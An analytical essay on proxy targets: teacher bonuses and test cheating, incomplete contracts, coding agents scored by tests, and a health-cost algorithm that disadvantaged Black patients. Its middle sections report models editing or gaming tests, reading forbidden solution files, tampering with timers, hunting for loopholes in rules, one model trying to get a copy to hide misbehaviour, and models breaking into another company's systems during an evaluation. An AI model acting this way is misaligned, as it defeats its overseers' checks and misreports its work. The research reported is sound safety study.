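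They also suggest remedies other than a weaker bonus, such as putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. One teacher could then earn a bonus for teaching basic skills while a colleague on a fixed salary taught higher-order thinking at a different time of day. This works only if the tasks can be separated, which may be difficult if, for example, pupils learn to enjoy puzzles during a good arithmetic lesson.

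Ownership is another remedy. Factory workers who earn a fixed sum per item may neglect the machines they use, but workers who own their machines bear the cost of the wear. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically received no bonus for sales or profit. That fits the model, since a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and has a reason to protect it. Schools cannot copy this, because teachers don't own what their pupils gain from a lesson.

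### Cheating and pass marks in Chicago

In 1996 the Chicago public schools began attaching serious consequences to a multiple-choice test they had used mainly to show teachers and parents how a child was progressing. If fewer than 15 percent of a school's pupils reached the national norm in reading, the district put the school on probation and could eventually close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. Pupils in some grades also needed minimum scores to move up to the next grade.

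The economists Jacob and Levitt estimated in *Rotten Apples* (2003) how often teachers or administrators cheated on this test. They had every pupil's answer to every question for grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and then stalled or fell, since pupils don't keep gains that come from altered answers. They also looked for strange patterns, such as a block of pupils who gave identical answers to a run of hard questions. In most classrooms these two signs were almost unrelated, but large jumps were far more common in the classrooms with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating.

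They estimate that between 3.4 and 5.6 percent of classrooms cheated on at least one part of the test each year, depending on the cutoff they used. The true figure is probably higher, because their method caught less than 60 percent of cases when they simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half a class.

In 2002 the school system let the researchers check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the ordinary test. The classes they most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest they lost 16.2 of those points. Classes with large gains but normal answer patterns had gained 20.6 points and kept all of them.

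The new policies also increased cheating in weaker classrooms. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, probation and the promotion rule each raised the rate of cheating on a given test by about half a percentage point, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 percent. Classrooms well above average, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change. The increases were large given that the threats were fairly mild, as the authority did not close any elementary school on probation during those years.

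Cheating is mainly a fault in the measure, as with the rat tails in Hanoi, and supervised testing can fix it. But cheating also damaged a background condition, the honest handling of answer sheets. People had always relied on teachers for this, and teachers had less reason to cheat when little depended on the scores.

Supervised testing would not have fixed another omission in Chicago. A school judged by how many pupils reach a set standard gets no credit when a pupil improves but remains below it, or when a pupil who would have passed anyway improves further. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) found that the city's least advantaged pupils did not score higher in mathematics or reading after accountability was introduced, and that the evidence of gains among the most advantaged was mixed. They infer that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers give to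 pupils of different abilities.

Jacob and Levitt's results fit this account. The teachers who cheated did so most often for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, the group just below the norm that counted towards probation. Even if the scores had been honest and accurate, the objective would have left out the weakest pupils' progress, because counting passes discards most of the information in the scores.

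### The trial in Andhra Pradesh

A school authority can avoid this problem by rewarding improvement at every level. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, tested a bonus of this kind in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They randomly assigned 300 rural government primary schools to three groups of 100. Teachers in the first group earned bonuses for their own pupils' gains, teachers in the second earned them for the whole school's gains, and the third group served as a comparison. The average bonus was about 3 percent of a year's salary.

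After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. The average of the two would move a median pupil to about the 59th percentile. Pupils at every starting level gained.

These pupils also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. These results are a fair test of the multitask prediction, because one teacher usually taught a class all its subjects and could easily have spent science time on extra arithmetic. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no sign that teachers gamed the scheme. Teachers didn't come to work more often, but they taught more, and more effectively, when they were there.

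Muralidharan and Sundararaman reconcile this with the multitask model by looking at how much work teachers do without a bonus. An earlier national study had found that a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. Whether a switch to coaching for the test harms pupils depends on how much good teaching it replaces. If an hour of good teaching adds one unit of knowledge and an hour of coaching adds half a unit, a diligent teacher who switches from 40 hours of good teaching to 45 hours of coaching reduces what pupils learn from 40 units to 22.5. A teacher who switches from only 10 hours of good teaching to 30 hours of coaching increases it from 10 units to 15.

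They also suggest that coaching may be a better substitute for teaching in India, where schools already focus on exams. If an hour of coaching were worth 0.9 of an hour of good teaching, even the diligent teacher's pupils would lose nothing. Frequent testing may also help pupils remember material that the tests don't cover.

The researchers could test science and social studies even though the bonus formula left them out, but scores in those subjects are poor measures of curiosity or creative thinking. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the idea that any bonus for scores must damage everything else, and weaker evidence against the original worry about qualities that no exam measures. The size of the bonus may also matter, because teachers who stood to gain 3 percent of their salary had much less reason to cheat than teachers who feared for their jobs.

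Results elsewhere were mixed. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite a randomised trial in Kenya in which group bonuses raised scores, but the gains did not last after the programme ended. The Kenyan researchers concluded that teachers had worked on short-term scores at the expense of lasting learning, although the effects of most educational programmes fade once the programmes end. Two trials, in New York and Tennessee, found that bonuses had no effect on learning. This evidence supports the conditional form of the multitask result better than the stark example of the 40 hours. The harm depends on how much effort teachers already make, how large the stakes are and which pupils' progress counts.

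### Incomplete contracts

The multitask model assumes that a teacher on a fixed salary will do a decent week's work and divide it sensibly among tasks. Few employment contracts describe this behaviour in detail. Economists and legal scholars call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties want in every circumstance, and nearly all contracts are incomplete in this sense.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday at a price of $200. The order doesn't mention rot or hurricanes, but the buyer presumably won't pay for rotten peas, and neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop. People may leave such conditions out because they don't think of them, because writing them down isn't worth the effort, or because a court couldn't verify whether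 they held. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately because they expect to renegotiate once they know more.

The computer scientist Hadfield-Menell, who also worked on the model of omitted attributes, and the law and economics scholar Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face much the same obstacles. A designer cannot foresee every situation, has limited time to refine a reward, and may want qualities that no known technique can turn into a reward. They conclude that faulty rewards are normal and largely unavoidable, and that researchers should plan for them.

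Human contracts mostly work because other institutions fill their gaps. In the paper's shorter 2019 version, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learns its route while the room is empty. When someone later puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't take vases into account.

A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. If she broke it, her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and custom also add unwritten terms to an agreement, which lawyers call implied terms. The worker's actual contract therefore includes a penalty for breaking the vase, while the robot has only its written reward.

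Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, most people would accept a broken vase, but they might not if the vase is sacred to those patients. Writing down a community's norms in enough detail to settle such cases would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They propose instead that AI systems, like human workers, should be able to predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn and count that predicted condemnation against those actions.

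The economists' remedy of a fixed wage does not carry over easily to robots. Weakening the incentive on a measurable task protects the unmeasured tasks only if something else already motivates the worker to do them. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, out of habit, conscience or interest in the pupils, but a robot that learns only from rewards has no incentive to carry boxes if it receives the same reward whatever it does.

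### Systems trained on human text

The robot in this argument has learned only from its reward. But developers train a language model to predict enormous quantities of human writing before they give it any reward, and that writing includes contract law, workplace complaints and advice about other people's belongings. The model can then explain why a worker should avoid the vase and why a medical emergency might change the answer. It has acquired much of the first ability that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask for, and developers did not have to write the norms down for it.

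This weakens their comparison between the worker and the machine, but it arguably supports their main conjecture. They predicted that any robust solution would have to draw on norms from outside the reward designed for a particular task, and human text is one source of such norms. It is incomplete, because people rarely write down the customs of a particular household or hospital ward. Newcomers learn those customs by watching and asking, which a model can do only if its developers give it the chance.

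The second ability is harder to get from text. Predicting that people would condemn an action doesn't by itself give the system a reason to avoid it. Developers can't fine a model or damage its career, although customers and courts can penalise the company that deploys it, and the company can then retrain it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think external penalties would be difficult to transfer to machines. They suggest an artificial counterpart to guilt, which would penalise the system whenever it predicts that outsiders would judge its action wrong. Developers could build this penalty into training, but the predicted judgement would then be a proxy too, and enough optimisation might lead the system to actions that the predictor wrongly classes as acceptable.

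People show the same gap between knowing a norm and following it. The Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets surely knew that it was wrong, and they were all subject to the institutions that fill the gaps in contracts. Those institutions had some effect, since most classrooms showed no sign of cheating, but cheating became more common in the weakest classrooms once the scores began to matter. Evidence that a language model understands what its instructions leave out is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave when ignoring those unstated requirements would raise its score. Researchers have to test that behavior separately.

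## Coding agents scored by tests

Researchers have tested whether AI systems respect unstated conditions more often in programming than in any other field, because a computer can check much of the work. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands until it reports that it has finished. Developers train and grade these agents largely on whether the finished program passes its tests.

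A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with an expected answer. If a function is supposed to recognise prime numbers, one test might check that it accepts 7.

### How passing becomes the reward

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build training tasks. They find a bug that programmers once fixed in a public software project and restore the project to its state before the fix. The agent receives this old copy and a description of the bug. When the agent finishes, the developers run tests that fail on the old copy and pass once the bug is fixed. They reward the agent if its work passes.

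In reinforcement learning, developers repeat this many times and adjust the model to make whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. They can do this on a very large scale because nobody has to read the code. But the reward is the same for a real repair and for anything else that makes the tests pass. If the tests for an addition function check only that 2 + 2 gives 4 and 3 + 5 gives 8, a program that stores those two answers gets the same reward as one that adds.

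This goal is fixed in advance, so the tests stay the same even if the agent discovers that one of them is wrong. Like an incomplete contract, the instruction to pass the tests relies on conditions that it doesn't state:

- The tests represent the behaviour that the user wants.
- Nobody alters the tests to get a pass.
- The agent keeps to the files and systems that the user meant it to use.

Tests can fail to represent what the user wants even if the agent breaks no rule. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but agents did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

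Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way its designer did not intend. The gap probably also includes honest mistakes. A weak programmer might get each feature to work alone but fail to make them work together, which could explain why smaller models did worse. To identify violations more reliably, researchers need tasks that an honest agent can't pass.

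### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written description. One version changes a single expected answer. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain integers between two limits. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. The other version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. An agent that follows the description will fail, so any pass is a violation and the ideal score is zero.

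ImpossibleBench altered the tests for 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and 349 from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to large software projects, so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. For the SWE-bench tasks, it checked that the original programmers' fix failed the altered tests. Agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, and they learned after each attempt which tests had failed. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

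GPT-5, the most capable of the eight models, passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9 percent of the puzzles with one altered answer. More capable models generally had higher violation rates, although Anthropic's newer Claude models had lower rates than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, despite being told not to. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs checked for the exact input in the test and returned the expected answer. Others counted how often the test had called them and gave a different answer the second time, and others returned an object that compares as equal to anything. These methods leave the tests unmodified, as instructed, but produce code that nobody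 would want.

A violation doesn't always show that the agent knowingly took a shortcut. One task was to make a database tool stop using two outdated option names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

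### Clearer instructions and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions. The loosest version told agents to follow the description and pass all tests, which was impossible, so a high pass rate under that instruction is weak evidence about the agents. The next version dropped the requirement to pass all tests. Under both versions, GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85 percent of the puzzles with contradictory tests. The strictest version told agents to stop if they found a flawed test and not to shape the code around it. GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent.

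The same change had much less effect on the SWE-bench tasks. Another change, which let agents end a task by asking for a human, had a large effect on the OpenAI models.

| Contradictory SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser instruction | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict instruction | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Strict instruction and a way to stop | 9% | 12% | much smaller drop |

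The strict instruction already told agents to stop when they found a flawed test. But the software made them continue for a fixed number of turns and kept telling them that their submissions had failed. The large drop for GPT-5 and o3 suggests that many of their violations happened because they had no honest way to finish. That reason doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.1's violations, most of which continued when the model could stop.

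Other fixes protect particular background conditions. Making the test files read-only stops agents from editing them, which helped with Claude Opus 4.1, but an agent can still write code that recognises the test's input. Hiding the tests reduced violations to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had used the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents submit several times with feedback involved a similar trade-off. Averaged over the models, it raised honest success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised violations on the contradictory tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

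### Shortcuts that the model can recognise

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that models may take shortcuts even when they can recognise them as such (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, 2025). In one task, the model had to speed up a script that trains a language model, while leaving the trained model almost unchanged. A scoring program timed the script and compared its output with a reference copy, so a script that copies the reference and skips the training scores extremely well.

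OpenAI's o3 took shortcuts in almost every attempt at this task. In other cases it tampered with the function that the scoring program used to measure time. When METR asked o3 whether such solutions matched the user's intentions, it answered that they did not. METR concluded that the models behaved this way despite understanding what users wanted.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, used another language model to judge whether o3 had made a genuine attempt. The judge found reward hacking in all ten runs. The experimenter then added a sentence telling o3 that it could not just copy the reference model and had to train its own, but this made no difference. A different sentence, warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, reduced the hacked runs to three out of ten.

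Ten runs of one task are little evidence, but the contrast is informative. The sentence about disqualification added a consequence for the score but didn't define cheating, so it could only help if o3 could already tell which solutions would count as cheating. When the experimenter removed that sentence and rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to taking shortcuts.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, another independent test, compared five models in four scenarios. Again, o3 took shortcuts most often, and it frequently did so after being told not to.

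### Answers left within reach

These results are from 2025, but the behaviour persists in newer models. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran the ImpossibleBench tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and each model passed between 78 and 100 percent of them. The earlier rates depended so much on the wording of the instructions that comparing them with these figures can't show whether models have become worse.

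Roth and colleagues built their own benchmark to test whether agents keep to the files they are supposed to use. They took 89 command-line tasks and added a directory containing the reference solution, the tests, and a note explaining what these files were for. Monitoring software recorded whether the agent opened the solution or the tests, so nobody had to judge its reasoning. The software did not detect other shortcuts, so agents may have taken shortcuts more often than the recorded rates show.

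GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5 percent of tasks when given no warning. This figure is hard to interpret because a programmer might reasonably look through every directory in a project. The rate was 15.9 percent after a general warning to avoid any vulnerability that would allow an unintended solution, 5.7 percent when the warning mentioned an information leak, and zero when the agent was instructed not to access files with solutions or tests.

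Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because designers can forbid cheating but can't name a loophole they haven't discovered. If designers knew about an exposed solution, they could remove it.

The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro instead rose from 47.7 percent without a warning to 59.8 percent with the general one. The model still opened the files in 16.3 percent of tasks after an explicit instruction not to read that directory. In one run, it considered in its recorded reasoning whether using the reference solution was an exploit and concluded that it was legitimate problem-solving. GLM-5.2, when told not to read the directory's contents, reasoned that the ban might still allow it to run the files. This is close to the literal-minded behaviour people once feared from AI systems, but the model had understood the rule and was looking for a gap in it.

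In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 was more open about a shortcut. It read a test file that contained a full reference implementation, used it to match the required behaviour exactly, and said so in its final report. It also offered to redo the task without the file. A user could correct that shortcut much more easily than a concealed one, but an automatic test would give both the same score.

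Agents took the shortcut more often on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more violations on tasks that were easier in their original form. The type of shortcut may explain the difference. Copying a solution takes little skill however hard the problem is, but satisfying contradictory tests in a large project requires understanding the project.

Gui found that, on hard problems, nearly every leading coding model in the study looked for an existing answer instead of working one out, even though the environment contained none. The harm can also reach people uninvolved in a test. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

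### What training on rewards adds

Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning itself increases this behaviour by comparing a model before and after that training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports this comparison for four pairs of openly available models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one setting, the agent has to complete several short tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The user will run a program that checks only whether every task has an answer in the right format. The agent exploits this check if it invents an answer and doesn't report the missing description.

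All four models exploited the settings more often after training, with relative increases from 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Developers train these models heavily on mathematics and code, so it makes sense that the effect is largest in coding, but it also spreads to other work.

The comparison can't show exactly what the models learned. Some of the untrained models were too weak to complete the more complicated tasks, so they had less opportunity to exploit those tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether the trained models had learned particular shortcuts or a general style of reasoning that leads to shortcuts.

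They tested two repairs similar to Zhong and colleagues'. Giving agents a way out of impossible tasks greatly reduced exploitation by models from OpenAI and xAI, but did not help the others on average. It worked best in the setting with the empty file, where the rate fell to 7 percent for xAI's Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. Telling the agent not to use a particular exploit reduced the average rate for every model but one. As with the planted solution files, the designer has to know about the exploit beforehand.

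### How capable is a model that cheats?

These shortcuts also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that it can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR bases this estimate on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends mostly on how it scores cheating attempts.

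| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. METR's usual method counts the attempt as a failure, which underestimates the model if it could have solved the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out cheating attempts removes several of the long tasks that provide the most information about GPT-5.6 Sol's limits, because the model cheated on them. Without those tasks, the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

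METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend. That judgement therefore relied less on the tests meant to measure the model's ability than on other evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that an agent can get nearly perfect scores on some of the other main benchmarks through hacking alone.

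A future model caught cheating less often would not necessarily be more honest. METR notes that OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents. But if a later model showed far fewer of them, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

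### Knowing a condition and acting on it

Writers on AI risk used to illustrate unstated conditions with stories about literal-minded machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined someone wishing for their mother, who is trapped in a burning building, to be farther from its centre. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building. The wish didn't mention her health, among many other things.

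In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that language models have weakened this worry. He grants that MIRI's researchers always expected an advanced AI to understand human values. But he says they also expected it to be hard to produce a function that people could consult and that would rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He thinks GPT-4 comes close, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether it is good. It also generally does what users mean instead of what they literally say. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

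Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligent AI to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part is shaping what the AI prefers. Human values are detailed, and an AI is safe only if those details enter its preferences as well as its predictions. Another participant compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger to ask what is good, which is easy to do but doesn't make a powerful AI follow the advice.

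Others thought this comparison was unfair because a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could apply its own understanding at every step. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Vojta Kovarik thinks current models do care about people's preferences, but he doubts that this would last under much greater optimisation pressure or competition from other things the model cares about.

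The coding experiments support Barnett's claim about understanding. When METR asked, o3 could tell that its solutions were not what the user wanted. Roth and colleagues needed only a plain sentence about solution files, not a definition in code, to stop GPT-5.6 Sol from opening them. The genie in Yudkowsky's story would have needed a far more detailed instruction.

The results also support the reply that understanding what the user wants is not enough. GPT-5 violated the description in more than half of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks even when instructed to stop. In the replication of METR's work, o3 ignored a direct ban on copying. More knowledge of what the user wanted would not have corrected this, because the instruction had already supplied it.

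Kovarik's version fits the evidence best. Stated conditions do influence these models, but how much depends on the model, how specific the instruction is and whether there is an honest way to finish. They have the least influence when the designer can only give a general warning, which is all a designer can give for conditions that nobody has thought of. The increase after reinforcement learning also suggests that training for test scores can make a model less likely to follow conditions that it understands. All of this evidence concerns behaviour, so it can't settle whether a model has preferences in the sense that Yudkowsky and his critics were arguing about.

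Barnett's idea of consulting a model has had a more direct test. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to read records of agents' work and flag cheating. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of the violations on the short puzzles, but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks, which were the closest to real work. Claude Opus 4 accepted the excuse about backward compatibility. The monitors missed these violations even though nobody had yet trained an agent to get past them. Newer models may well do better.

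## Health-care cost used as a measure of health need

A coding agent's tests cover only what developers thought to write down. A goal learned from records of real people can cover more, but the process that produced the records can also leave things out. This happened with software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. Health systems used the scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

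### What the score predicted and decided

The study used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict their total medical spending for the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted spending was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

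Health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need. The developer used future cost to represent need, but cost tracks need only if patients with equal need receive equal care. Unlike the fertile soil in Saxony, this background condition was already missing when the developer chose the proxy.

Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations in hospital and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why insured Black patients might still receive less care, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or white doctor. Those with a Black doctor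 accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

### Sicker at the same score

Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same scores, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses do not fully explain the gap.

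To estimate how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing a relatively healthy white patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated the swap until the next two candidates were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Selecting patients by need would probably produce a smaller share of Black patients than the second figure, because the swaps brought in only Black patients. Some white patients below the threshold were presumably also sicker than people above it.

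### Why accuracy did not expose the fault

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who compared predictions with actual spending, even separately by race, would have found little wrong. Because Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, a more accurate prediction of cost would still have understated their need.

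An auditor who has data on illness can still miss the fault by looking only at averages. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed synthetic records that the original researchers had released in place of real ones to protect patients' privacy. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35, and the average in the records was 1.36.

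The score predicted 0.78 conditions too few for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too many for healthier groups. These errors disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. The high-blood-pressure group contained 49 percent of Black patients' records, compared with 33 percent of white patients', and within that group the shortfall was 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients.

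*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a measure of health need. This is plausible for checks that use spending as the outcome. But comparing the score with illness within each racial group is also a fairly ordinary check, and it revealed the problem. It was unusual because the researchers had the algorithm's scores, insurance claims and medical records for the same patients.

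### Two patients with the same illnesses

An invented example shows why more data doesn't help. Ruth and Carol have equally severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Ruth lives near a clinic and sees her specialists regularly, and patients like her cost $12,000 a year on average. Carol has no car and can't easily leave work, so she misses many appointments, and patients like her cost $7,000. If the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, it will accept Ruth and reject Carol even when the model predicts cost accurately.

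Suppose spending among patients like Carol has a standard deviation of $5,000. With records for only four of them, the developer's average will typically be off by about $2,500, and Carol might get in by luck. With 10,000 records, the typical error is only $50, so the model will reject her almost every time. The extra records make the prediction of her spending more precise but contain no information about the care she needed and didn't get.

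More information about each patient can make the ranking worse. A model given only diagnoses would predict the same cost for Ruth and Carol, about $9,500 if patients like them were equally common. If the developer adds last year's spending, the model's cost predictions improve, but it ranks Ruth above Carol.

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used the released care-management data to train two models to predict cost. The larger model used 150 variables, and the smaller one used 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. For any number of places in the programme, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

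They also prove that, in models where a variable has a linear effect, leaving it out must help if, among people who are otherwise alike, it tends to rise with the proxy but fall with the true outcome, or the reverse. But if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, extra information generally improves predictions of both. A developer who has only the proxy can't tell from the data which case applies, and has to know something about how the records were made.

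### Predicting illness instead

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the patients each model placed in its top 3 percent.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
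|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it predicted, but the differences were modest compared with the change in who was in the top group. The share of Black patients in that group nearly doubled when the model predicted illness instead of total cost. The developer could have made this change without using race as an input or inventing a new statistical method.

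Doctors, who made many of the enrolment decisions, corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, while choosing those predicted to have the most conditions would have produced 26.9 percent.

Changing the target can also help groups that nobody set out to check. Modenesi and colleagues trained a simple model on cost and found that it overestimated women's number of chronic conditions by 0.73 relative to men. A similar model trained on illness had no detectable gap between the sexes and only a small gap of 0.13 conditions between Black and white patients. Adjusting the cost model to equalise its results by race could have left the gap between men and women in place.

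The number of recorded conditions is still a proxy for health need. Doctors can only diagnose patients they see, and Black patients in the original study had fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94 for white patients. The records may therefore understate their illnesses too. Predicting illness also still relies on the health systems' first assumption, that the sickest patients are the ones a nurse can help most, which is not necessarily true.

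### The developer and the regulators

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to include better measures of health in a future version.

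New York regulators also responded within days. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* describes a letter from the state's financial and health departments telling UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, to prove that it was not racially biased or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune (2019), the departments objected specifically to the algorithm's reliance on historic spending. UnitedHealth defended the product, describing it as part of a broader tool for analysing patients' needs.

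Federal rules have since addressed such tools, but focus on their inputs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts, first to identify decision tools that use variables measuring race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This duty would cover the 2019 algorithm because it used age and sex. A similar tool that used none of the listed characteristics might not be covered, even if it predicted cost and had the same fault.

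Another legal route that has narrowed is disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent. The principle fits this case closely because the developer had deliberately excluded race. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that a new rule from the federal health department ends its use under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers federally funded programmes.

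### The case for cost

Cost has advantages as a target. Insurers already have a claim for almost everything they pay for, whereas they may have laboratory results for only some patients. An auditor can also check a payment against a bill. Counts of diagnoses are easier to inflate, and if they determined who entered a programme, clinics would have some reason to record more diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, since one aim of the programmes was to save money. They note that the Society of Actuaries had also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

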